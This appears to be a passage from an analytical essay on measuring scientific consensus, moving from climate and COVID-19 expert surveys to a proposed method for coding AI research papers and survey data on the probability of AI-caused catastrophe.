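| Carlton | 91.9% | 96.7% | 2.6 |
| Stenhouse | 73% | 93% | 5 |
| Doran and Zimmerman | 82% | 97.4% | 8 |

A factor of two is plausible, since a student who thinks the warming is natural may not want to spend a career studying it. A factor of eight is much less plausible, but that estimate depends on only two dissenters among 77 specialists. If there had been four dissenters, the factor would have been about four.

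Gallup's 1991 survey found that agreement did not rise with expertise, which is weak evidence against selection. If the field had mainly attracted people who already agreed, specialists should have agreed more than other scientists by then. If specialists learn from the evidence, the gap should widen as evidence accumulates, which fits the later surveys. Still, Gallup's group of researchers was small, and the subject may not yet have been divisive enough to deter skeptics from entering the field.

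Researchers could get better evidence by asking earth science students for their views before they specialize and again ten years later. If knowledge explains the gradient, future climate researchers should start with about the same opinions as their classmates and change their minds as they learn. If selection explains it, they should agree more than their classmates from the start, and skeptics should be more likely to leave the field. Records of rejected manuscripts and job applications would show whether journals and departments add to the effect. Researchers would also have to compare people with similar politics, because ideology predicted the meteorologists' opinions better than expertise did.

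Selection wouldn't necessarily make the specialists wrong. Few people who reject evolution become evolutionary biologists, and biologists' agreement about evolution is still well founded. But the more selection explains the gradient, the less outsiders can learn about the evidence from the higher figure among specialists.

### Miller's conditions

Philosophers have asked when outsiders can treat agreement as a sign of knowledge. Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, argued that consensus is neither necessary nor sufficient for presuming knowledge, since other things can also make people agree. He thought knowledge was the best explanation for a consensus when the group is large and uncoerced, and its members share no interest or bias that could account for their agreement. Soviet biologists' support for Lysenko's theories fails this test because dissenters risked being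 sent to the Gulag.

Miller replied in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that even a large and varied group can agree on something false, because different biases can push people the same way. For example, most medical researchers thought for about 30 years from the mid-1950s that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. An eminent scientist seemed to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself with antibiotics. He later shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the bacteria's role in ulcers.

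Miller proposed three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation of a consensus:

1. The members share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so that they are agreeing on the same thing.
2. They rely on varied lines of evidence that all appear to agree.
3. They are socially diverse, for example in their sex, nationality and sources of funding.

He uses an imaginary case to explain why the third is needed. In it, epidemiologists and chemists use different methods and all conclude that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies funded every study. Their agreement looks impressive only to someone who doesn't know about the funding.

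In Miller's account, agreement that fails the conditions gives outsiders no additional reason to believe a claim, though the claim may still be true.

Survey percentages don't show whether a consensus meets these conditions. Miller describes Steve Fuller's argument that a poll finds only "accidental" agreement, because pollsters don't check that everyone understands the question the same way. Some respondents to the 2008 survey puzzled over "significant" and "pre-1800's", which supports Fuller's point. Evidence that the climate consensus meets the second condition comes from the research itself, including temperature records, the physics of greenhouse gases and successful predictions such as Manabe's. The surveys do provide some information about diversity, but it isn't reassuring, since about 90% of the 2008 respondents worked at American institutions.

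One objection is that the diversity condition is too strict. Science excluded most women and most of the world's population for centuries and still produced good theories. Miller answers that those theories may have deserved less confidence than they received. He cites research suggesting that biologists overlooked the egg's active role in fertilization because they thought of it as a passive sleeping beauty. That is a good example for biology, but it's less clear what more diverse physicists would have found wrong with Newton's laws. Miller also treats diversity as a matter of degree, which makes the condition easier to defend but leaves open how much diversity is enough.

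### Vickers's 95% threshold

In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) argues that a scientific claim is safe from being overturned if at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call it a "scientific fact" and their community is large, international and diverse. He says that no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned.

The requirement for an international community helps him with the case of continental drift. American, British and Australian scientists were biased towards dismissing the idea from the 1930s to the 1950s, but those in some other countries, such as South Africa, were more open to it.

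His historical claim is hard to check because hardly anyone surveyed scientists before the late twentieth century. Historians have to guess whether 95% of the relevant researchers would have called the acid theory of ulcers a fact. Once a theory has failed, it's tempting to conclude that support for it must have been below 95%.

### The ten-second survey

Vickers has since tried to make such percentages easier to obtain. According to Coda Story, an early trial asked colleagues about the colour of grass, but it led to a philosophical argument and produced almost no usable data. Many people replied, however, which encouraged him to try a simpler question.

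For *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues e-mailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries in June 2023. Nearly all the invitations came from someone at the scientist's own institution. They linked to a single statement, that "Science has put it beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Each scientist could vote only once, choosing one of five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

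The team received 6,807 replies, a response rate of 33.9%, compared with 25% in the 2019 climate survey. Of those who replied, 93.2% agreed or strongly agreed. Among physicists, 93.5% agreed, so including scientists from unrelated fields doesn't explain why the overall figure wasn't higher.

Taken literally, that result falls short of Vickers's 95%, even though hardly any scientist seriously doubts the claim. Some respondents may have thought that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt. One explained that a virus triggers COVID-19 but lifestyle and other illnesses also help to cause it.

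Whether a result reaches 95% can also depend on the arithmetic. Vickers and colleagues point out that one could leave out neutral answers, or count "strongly" answers twice. Suppose that, of 100 scientists, 70 strongly agree, 22 agree, 4 are neutral, 3 disagree and 1 strongly disagrees:

| | Neutral answers included | Neutral answers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer counts once | 92.0% | 95.8% |
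| "Strongly" answers count twice | 94.7% | 97.0% |

The same answers meet the threshold by two of the four methods and miss it by the other two.

Wording had an even larger effect in Argentina. Only 78% of respondents at CONICET, the country's main public research body, agreed with the original statement. Six months later, the team sent the institution's scientists a Spanish statement that scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19, and 142 of 143 respondents agreed. "Beyond reasonable doubt" may sound awkward to Spanish speakers, or the scientists may have taken the first question as a philosophical one because the person who invited them had introduced herself as a philosopher. The team didn't assign the two wordings at random, so some of the difference could be due to who replied.

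Late responses to the survey also suggest that people who don't respond are less likely to agree. Halfway through, agreement stood at 95.2%. About 89% of the 2,302 people who answered after that, when most institutions had sent a reminder, agreed. If everyone who never replied had agreed at that rate, the figure for all 20,085 people would be about 91%. In a 2024 survey of astrobiologists that used the same method, agreement also fell after the third day, by 2.3 points. If climate surveys follow this pattern, they slightly overstate agreement.

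Vickers and colleagues disagree with the joint paper about how narrowly to define experts. They warn that a small group of specialists may be self-selected or form an echo chamber, and prefer to survey many scientists across broad fields. Their network had grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 researchers by January 2025, but the organizers were still looking for permanent funding (Linköping University, 2025).

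The team now recommends comparing results with a baseline instead of a fixed threshold. If only 93% of scientists agree that a virus causes COVID-19, then 93% agreement on a climate claim, measured in the same way, would also indicate a solid consensus. The existing climate figures can't be compared this way because none of those surveys asked whether science had put the claim "beyond reasonable doubt". Researchers could make the comparison by sending the network a statement about the cause of recent warming that opens with the same words as the COVID-19 statement.

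## What coding the AI research literature would find

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI papers accept or reject a specific claim about catastrophe, as Oreskes and the 2013 team did for human-caused warming. But researchers have measured how much of the AI literature is about safety and reviewed what the safety papers study. Their results allow some predictions about what a count of positions on catastrophic risk would find and show where such a count could go wrong.

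### The nearest existing study

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) came closest. It compared AI safety research, which mostly tries to anticipate risks from capable systems, with AI ethics research, which focuses more on injustice and other harm that AI already causes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers published up to July 2025, and used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas. Only 163 papers scored high on at least one measure.

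They used a second model to record whether each of those 163 papers endorsed, qualified, contested or merely described the risks and remedies it discussed. Of the 1,254 stances recorded, 70.9% endorsed the risk or remedy, 26.3% qualified it and 1.4% contested it. Counting only the stances that endorsed or contested, as in the climate reviews, gives 98% agreement. Counting the qualified stances as not agreeing lowers this to 72%.

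Neither figure measures agreement about catastrophe, because the stances range from discrimination to independent audits, and authors naturally endorse the remedies they propose. About 55 of the 163 papers fell under the theme "Anticipating catastrophe while contesting its framing", which combines warnings about catastrophe with objections to such warnings, so the 55 can't be counted as agreeing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also didn't check the stances against human judgement, and they had chosen the 163 papers for being unusual.

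### How much of the literature is about safety

Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that AI safety research ignores harm to Black people. To test this, they needed a count of safety papers, so they used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on safety and reliability among the generative AI papers that universities and companies published between January 2020 and March 2025.

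| Count | Safety papers | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro, 2020 | 34 | 6,946 conference papers | 0.5% |
| Silva and Oduro, 2025 | 1,282 | 20,160 conference papers | 6.4% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, universities | 438 | 3,140 papers on generative AI | 14% |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, companies | 255 | 1,272 papers on generative AI | 20% |

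The shares differ partly because the studies use different denominators and definitions. Silva and Oduro left out ordinary reliability research. The growth in their count continues an older trend, since *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) had already found a significant increase in safety research since 2015.

Most safety papers are not directly about catastrophe. Of the 2,182 safety papers Silva and Oduro counted, 72% were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or alignment training (training a model to behave as intended). Only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

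Silva and Oduro conclude that research on catastrophic risk makes up 1.3% of the field's output. This figure is probably too low, because they assigned each paper a single main subject and so could have missed, for example, interpretability research meant to help catch models that deceive their users. They also found that 37% of safety abstracts don't describe any harm, which is better evidence than the 1.3% figure that many safety papers would take no position.

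### Reviews of the papers and the arguments

For an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 candidates, kept 383, and sorted those into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included some papers that discuss existential risk directly.

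Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argued from this that AI safety is much broader than existential risk. The conclusion is fair, but it partly reflects how they searched. The search term "robust" brought in many papers on noisy data, and the review left out most preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and all forum posts, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. They acknowledged these omissions.

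Arguments about existential risk are also often published outside journals. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) assesses the evidence that AI systems with the wrong goals would seek power. It refers readers to four works for the general argument that AI could pose an existential risk, and two of them are books. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that hardly any scholarly publications develop a systematic case against the risk, and takes the three arguments it examines from popular media. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) cites pieces from the *Telegraph*, *The Hill* and Vox. A count limited to journals would miss a lot of the debate, and probably more of the skeptical side than of the other.

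One well-known precedent for coding the values in machine-learning papers is a study by Abeba Birhane and five colleagues. They took 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and recorded the values expressed in more than 3,500 sentences. They read the introduction, discussion and conclusion as well as the abstract. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), reports that two people coded 40% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.61. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), citing the 2021 version of the study, reports that performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers.

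A sample of 100 papers was enough to study values that most papers express, but it would be far too small to study positions on catastrophe. If 1% of papers took a position, the researchers could expect to find only one such paper in the sample.

### A ladder of AI claims

Claims about AI and catastrophe differ in strength at least as much as the climate claims do:

1. AI can cause serious harm.
2. AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or harm of comparable scale.
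3. The chance that it does so by 2100 is at least 5%.
4. It will probably do so by 2100.

Anyone who accepts one of these claims should also accept the ones above it. Almost everyone would agree that AI can cause serious harm, since that includes discrimination and fatal accidents. It is also hard to reject the claim that a catastrophe is possible, because even a researcher who puts the chance at one in a million has to accept it. The 5% claim would be more useful because papers would differ on it more. The 5% threshold is arbitrary, and another study could use 1% or 10%, but the researchers should set it before they read any papers.

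The climate claim was about something that had already happened. Humans either caused most of the recent warming or didn't, and scientists can be more or less sure which. Nobody can yet observe whether AI causes a catastrophe, so an author's view is a probability, and anyone counting views has to choose a cutoff between 0% and 100%.

The choice of claim can greatly change what the consensus appears to be. Suppose that 100 authors all put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. They all agree that the chance is at least 5%, and they all agree that a catastrophe probably won't happen, so a newspaper could truthfully report either unanimous alarm or unanimous reassurance. Now suppose that half of them say 5% and the other half 50%. All 100 still agree that the chance is at least 5%, although the two halves' estimates differ by a factor of ten.

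Like future warming, the chance of a catastrophe also depends on what companies and governments do. Many authors therefore make conditional claims, such as that a system could escape human control if its developers gave it the wrong goals. Such a claim supports only the view that a catastrophe is possible, unless the author also thinks developers are likely to make that mistake.

### A seven-level scale for the 5% claim

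The scale from the 2013 review can be adapted to the 5% claim. The sample wordings here are invented.

| Level | Position in the abstract | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicit, with a number of 5% or more | "We put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 10%." |
| 2 | Explicit, with no number | "There is a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within decades." |
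| 3 | Implicit | "Since developers are on course to lose control of their systems, we propose an emergency shutdown." |
| 4 | None, undecided, or about priorities only | "Even a remote chance of catastrophe justifies better oversight." |
| 5 | Implicit | "Since people will always be able to switch AI off, regulators should concentrate on bias." |
| 6 | Explicit, with no number | "The risk of extinction from AI is negligible." |
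| 7 | Explicit, with a number below 5% | "We estimate the chance of extinction at under 0.1%." |

Papers at levels 1 to 3 endorse the claim, and those at levels 5 to 7 reject it. The most important rule is that proposing a precaution doesn't count as endorsement. Schulte pointed out that people can insure against a risk without thinking it likely. That was a weak objection to counting papers about cutting emissions as endorsements, but it is a strong one here, because a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% may well spend a career trying to reduce it.

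The same rule has to apply to critics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention one argument, from ethics papers that confront safety research, that the focus on future threats obscures the harm AI already causes. Someone could hold that view and still put the chance of catastrophe above 5%, so it belongs at level 4. They also mention an argument that people who fear losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. That is closer to an implicit rejection, though an author who says it about today's systems might expect later ones to be different.

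Raters should record the different kinds of level 4 paper separately. The 2013 team didn't, and had to reread a sample afterwards to estimate how many were undecided. Raters should also write down any probability a paper gives. An estimate of 3% counts as a rejection on this scale, though the author may be quite alarmed, and recording the number would let readers recount the paper at a threshold of 1%. Level 2 will be the hardest to apply, because one author could use "substantial chance" to mean 2% and another could use it to mean 40%.

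### Where to search, and how to treat preprints

Web of Science and Scopus cover the journals, but machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, so the study would also need to search the official conference proceedings. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) used two search strings that the study could adapt. The looser one combines terms for AI with words such as "catastrophic", "existential" or "extinction" and with "risk" or "harm". The stricter one requires set phrases such as "existential risk".

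"Existential risk" is a less neutral search term than "global climate change" was, because people who worry about such a risk are more likely to use the term. Skeptics may prefer "doom", "hype" or "science fiction", so the search should include those terms, along with "superintelligence" and "loss of control".

A random sample of all the other AI papers would show how much the keyword search had missed. The sample would have to be large, because even if 3,000 randomly chosen papers contained no rejections, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, by the same calculation as for Oreskes's 928. Among 69,290 conference papers, that rate would mean 69 rejections, possibly more than the keyword search had found.

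Leaving out preprints would exclude a large part of safety research, but including them carelessly would distort the result. For their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. That was a sensible way to map safety research. In a study of agreement it would inflate endorsement, since the labs include the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. Three rules would help:

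- Draw preprints at random from the AI categories of arXiv, the main preprint server, whoever wrote them.
- Count each work once, even if it has appeared both as a preprint and in a journal.
- Report the results for preprints and peer-reviewed papers separately, and by year, because a paper from 2018 was about much weaker systems than one from 2026.

### One literature, two headlines

The choice of search could matter more than anything the raters do. Suppose two teams use the seven-level scale on the same literature. One searches for papers with phrases such as "existential risk" in the abstract. The other takes every AI paper from the same years, including all those the first team found. The numbers in this table are invented.

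| | Narrow search | Broad search |
|---|---|---|
| Papers found | 400 | 20,000 |
| Endorse the 5% claim | 108 | 120 |
| Reject it | 12 | 80 |
| Take no position | 280 | 19,800 |
| Endorsements, among papers that take a position | 90% | 60% |
| Endorsements, among all papers | 27% | 0.6% |
| Papers that don't reject the claim | 97% | 99.6% |

The two teams could accurately report very different figures: the first that nine in ten papers that take a position put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more, and the second that fewer than one in a hundred of all AI papers do.

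The results still conflict when both teams use the same denominator. Among papers that take a position, endorsement is 90% in the narrow search and 60% in the broad one, because most of the skeptics in this example didn't use the first team's phrases. Someone using Powell's method could also report 97% or 99.6% agreement by counting only rejections as disagreement.

The broad search is more vulnerable to rating errors, which were an issue in the dispute over the 2013 review. If raters mistook 1% of the 19,800 papers that state no position for rejections, the number of rejections would rise from 80 to 278, and endorsement among papers rated as taking a position would fall from 60% to 30%. If they mistook the same papers for endorsements, endorsement would rise to 80%.

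### Whether silence could count for either side

Silence about the cause of warming in climate abstracts is fairly good evidence of agreement because researchers had largely stopped arguing about it. The argument about AI continues, with prominent researchers signing opposing statements and survey respondents giving widely different probabilities. Counting AI papers that state no position as agreement would therefore assume a consensus that nobody has shown to exist.

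Counting them as dissent is no better. Someone who writes about recognizing faces in photographs has no reason to mention human extinction, whatever he or she thinks about it. Suppose that 99% of papers by authors who accept the 5% claim are silent about it, and 99.5% of papers by authors who reject it (these numbers are invented too). If the two groups write equally many papers, the chance that the author of a silent paper accepts the claim is

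$$\frac{0.99}{0.99+0.995} \approx 49.9\%$$

It was 50% before anyone looked at the paper, so the silence is almost worthless as evidence.

The proportion of papers that take no position doesn't show whether a question is settled either. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how far about 17,900 highly cited papers on superconductivity supported each of nine theories of how it works. Physicists still disagree about how it works in high-temperature superconductors, and about 70% of the papers scored zero on every theory. The share of climate abstracts that took no position was similar, at 66% to 69%, even though the main question in that field is settled.

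The scores ran from "not relevant" to "fully supportive", so a paper that argued against a theory had no separate score. Coding AI papers on such a scale would not distinguish critics from people who had never raised the subject.

### What can be predicted

Most technical papers would probably take no position. Only 9.2% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's count were mainly about safety or ethics. If none of the other papers mention catastrophe in their abstracts, at most 9.2% of all papers could endorse the claim. The real figure would probably be far lower, because few of the safety papers are about catastrophe and few technical abstracts are likely to include a probability.

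The papers that do take a position would probably come largely from authors who are already concerned, though this is less certain. A researcher who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to write a paper about it, which could explain the shortage of scholarly work arguing against existential risk. But there could also be a shortage because skeptics tried to write such papers and found that the arguments didn't hold up, so the shortage alone can't show that the authors are a biased group.

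More rejections would probably come from ethics papers than from safety papers. Of the 32 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as confronting the other field, 26 were ethics papers. A team that searched only safety venues would miss most of these papers.

The size of the majority among papers that take a position is much harder to predict. A narrow search would probably find more endorsements than rejections, but the majority could change by tens of percentage points depending on the search terms, the threshold and the rule about precautions.

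### Language models as raters

The 2013 team needed 24 volunteers to rate about 12,000 abstracts. A broad search of AI papers would be larger, so researchers would be tempted to have language models do the rating. How well this works depends on how explicitly the papers state their positions.

The most relevant test is *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026), which examined whether cognitive scientists treat certain mathematical models as descriptions of what the brain does or only as useful tools. Authors often imply their view on this without stating it. Three language models from different companies scored 6,858 passages from 210 articles on a seven-band scale, following written rules.

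Kucuk and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and about 0 when their scores are unrelated. It was 0.80 overall but only 0.14 for the 859 passages in the three middle bands. Part of that drop occurs because the middle passages differ little from one another, so small disagreements between raters lower the correlation a lot. The low figure is still a concern for the AI study, where most of the difficult decisions would be between an implicit position and none.

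The models agreed much better on which articles leaned further towards one view, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.97 between pairs. That would be enough to rank AI papers by how much worry they express. Counting the papers on each side is harder, because the count depends on exactly where each model sets the boundary between views, and two of the models scored passages on average more than four points lower than the third on a 100-point scale.

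High agreement can also be misleading. An early version of the instructions told the models which band to choose by default and roughly how common each band was. Removing those hints lowered the reliability score by about 0.04. Instructions for an AI study should therefore not mention that most papers are expected to be silent. Kucuk and colleagues also point out that models may agree because they learned from similar data. The study's only human standard was one expert's ratings of 251 passages.

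When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their own scores with their model's, kappa was 0.48 for how far papers engaged with the other field and 0.38 for how far they combined the two fields' ideas. These values rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the two researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. The higher figures therefore don't measure independent agreement, and the same is true of the second round of the 2013 ratings.

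Results on other tasks vary:

- Models did fairly well on short texts. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), their ratings of the stance in 200 short answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the median of three human ratings. Even so, the two fell on the same side of neutral only 80.5% of the time.
- Scientific abstracts can be difficult even when the question is factual. For *When AI Meets Science* (2026), five people and a model identified the research methods in 911 abstracts and classed them as AI or not. Kappa between the people and the model was 0.58, and the people agreed with one another about equally well.
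- Models did worse when they had to judge what the evidence as a whole supports. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) reports that their verdicts matched the reference labels 60.3% of the time when they had one abstract chosen by experts, and 52.2% when they had five that a search had retrieved.

The last result is a reason to have models rate one paper at a time and to count the ratings separately, instead of asking a model to sum up the literature. Models shouldn't search for the papers either. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), the best research agent found only 53.7% of the sources on an expert list. Having the same model assess a paper repeatedly hardly improved its agreement with human reviewers, but disagreement between different models was a useful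 sign that an expert should check the paper.

For the AI study, two models from different companies could rate every abstract. People would then read every paper that either model rated as taking a position, and a random sample of those that both rated as taking none. The reading would be manageable because few papers take a position. This process would also guard against bias from the models, a problem climate researchers didn't have, since the companies that make the models have a stake in the answer.

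### Asking the authors

No rater, human or machine, can find out what authors think if their paper takes no position. The 2013 team asked authors to rate their own papers but didn't ask for their personal views, so it couldn't separate authors who accepted the claim from authors whose papers happened to mention it. A study of AI papers should ask authors both where their paper belongs on the seven-level scale and what probability they personally give to an AI catastrophe by 2100.

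The survey should go to every author whose paper takes a position and to a random sample of the rest. If 2,000 researchers whose papers take no position were invited and 14% replied, as in 2013, there would be 280 answers, giving a margin of error of about 6 points either way. That margin wouldn't account for bias if worried authors were more likely to reply.

The most informative comparison would be between the probabilities given by researchers whose papers took a position and those whose papers were silent. In the invented example, the narrow search found 90% endorsement among papers that took a position. If the two groups gave similar probabilities, the 90% might be a fair guide to opinion in the field. If most researchers with silent papers said 1%, the 90% would describe only the people who had chosen to write about the subject.

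## What surveys of AI researchers show by the same standards

Surveys can reach the many AI researchers who have never written about catastrophe. In the largest recent survey, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster at 10%. A median doesn't measure agreement, though, and these researchers are far more divided than climate specialists are about the cause of recent warming. About half gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave at least 25%.

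### The newest surveys

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% found it not at all plausible. Almost 40% wanted companies to develop the most advanced systems more slowly. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which probably describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development.

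*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see the rest of the group's answers, and answer again. For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, its 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm in the next five years at 10% or more if companies and governments carry on as they are. But the study's threshold for catastrophe was low. It required over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large.

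The separate answers also don't determine an overall probability. If each of the 18 risks had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1-0.9^{18}$, or about 85%, if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, used a much higher threshold in late spring 2026, when it asked its panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, calls the institute's polls the best attempt at an answer and concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds are still worrying. The panel has also forecast harms far less severe than mass death. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts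 gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly.

Most of the argument about AI researchers' opinions concerns a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts conducted the fourth in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the previous survey.

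Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, describes a survey by AI Impacts, which e-mailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 in six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. In the main question, AI Impacts asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives the same median and a mean of 18%.

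The earlier surveys all had a median of 5% on their most general question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the project ran them.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

Respondents in 2016 answered a different question, about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The five possible outcomes ranged from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives median chances of 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, from best to worst. These add up to 80% rather than 100% because the median for each outcome can come from a different person.

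In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. According to Portfolio, 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. The response rate was 4%, and the team seems to have excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Both figures come from AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison.

The 3% is compatible with the median of 10%, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about harm that is already happening. AI Impacts found the same order of concerns in 2024. 83% of its respondents thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

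### What a median probability measures

The climate surveys reported the share of scientists who accept a claim. A median probability is the middle answer when everyone's answers are put in order, which is a different kind of number. Suppose that ten researchers give these chances of an AI catastrophe:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 75%

The median of the ten answers is 5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth, and the mean is 14.8%. Half of the ten researchers give at least 5%. A newspaper could report that researchers put the risk at 5%, although none of them gave that answer. It could also report a risk of about 15%, although the mean would be 8% without the highest answer.

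To get an agreement rate, one has to choose a threshold $t$ and count the people whose probability $p_i$ reaches it:

$$A(t)=\frac{\text{number of people with } p_i \ge t}{\text{number of people}}$$

For these ten people, agreement is 80% at a threshold of 1%, 50% at 5%, 40% at 10%, and 10% at 50%. The median is roughly the threshold at which agreement is 50%, so a median of 5% means the group is evenly split on whether the chance is at least 5%. The median doesn't show how far apart the two halves are. If five people had said 4% and five had said 6%, the median would still be 5% and half would still give at least 5%, but the ten would hardly disagree.

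A median can also exaggerate a change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if 49% of a group say 10% or more and most of the rest say 5%, the median is 5%. Once a few more people move to 10%, the median doubles.

Something like that probably happened between the last two AI Impacts surveys. According to AI Impacts, a third to a half of respondents gave 10% or more in 2023, depending on the question. In 2024, 51% did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer to the main question of 16.2% for 2023. The 2024 mean was 18.3%, only about two points higher, so researchers seem to have become only slightly more worried.

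### How many accept weak and strong claims

The published figures are enough to put rough agreement rates on a ladder of AI claims, from weak to strong.

| Claim | Share who accept it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| The field should do more safety research | 72% | AI Impacts, 2024 |
| Self-improving AI could plausibly be a major risk to humanity within five years | 64% | Cybernews, 2026 |
| The chance of extinction or similar is at least 5% | At least half | AI Impacts, 2023 |
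| It is at least 10% | 51% | AI Impacts, 2024 |
| It is at least 25% | 26% | AI Impacts, 2024 |
| It is above 50% | At most 26% | AI Impacts, 2024 |

The last row follows from the one above it, and the true share is probably much lower.

Researchers can accept the first claim without expecting any catastrophe. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to prioritize safety more, up from 47% in the 2016 survey. But it described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which would include work on making delivery robots more reliable.

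The 64% figure has a wide 95% interval, about 54% to 72%, because the survey was so small. People can also call something "plausible" without thinking it likely. The 51% figure has a narrower interval, about 48% to 54%, but this includes values below half, so it doesn't establish a majority even if the people who replied were representative. The figure also combines 1,489 people's answers to three slightly different questions.

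The clearest majority in the 2024 answers is the 74% who put the chance of a catastrophe below 25%. The survey supports both an optimistic summary, that three-quarters of AI researchers think a catastrophe is unlikely, and a pessimistic one, that half of them see at least a one-in-ten chance of it. No figure in the table comes near the 95% that Vickers requires before he treats a scientific claim as safe.

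Sorting AI researchers into two camps, as Anderegg and colleagues did with climate researchers, would also work badly. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that machines that outperform people at every task were more likely to have good effects than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad effects, on the scale of human extinction. So about a third of all respondents were optimists who saw a real possibility of such a disaster.

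Individual answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which also reports 241 language models' answers to the same question. The models' 10% isn't independent evidence, because they were trained on text that people wrote, including text about these surveys.

### Who counts as an expert

Most of the climate surveys asked about a claim that climatologists who work on attribution have investigated. No specialty covers the chance of an AI catastrophe in the same way. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, security specialists know how attackers behave, and forecasters have practice estimating the probability of events.

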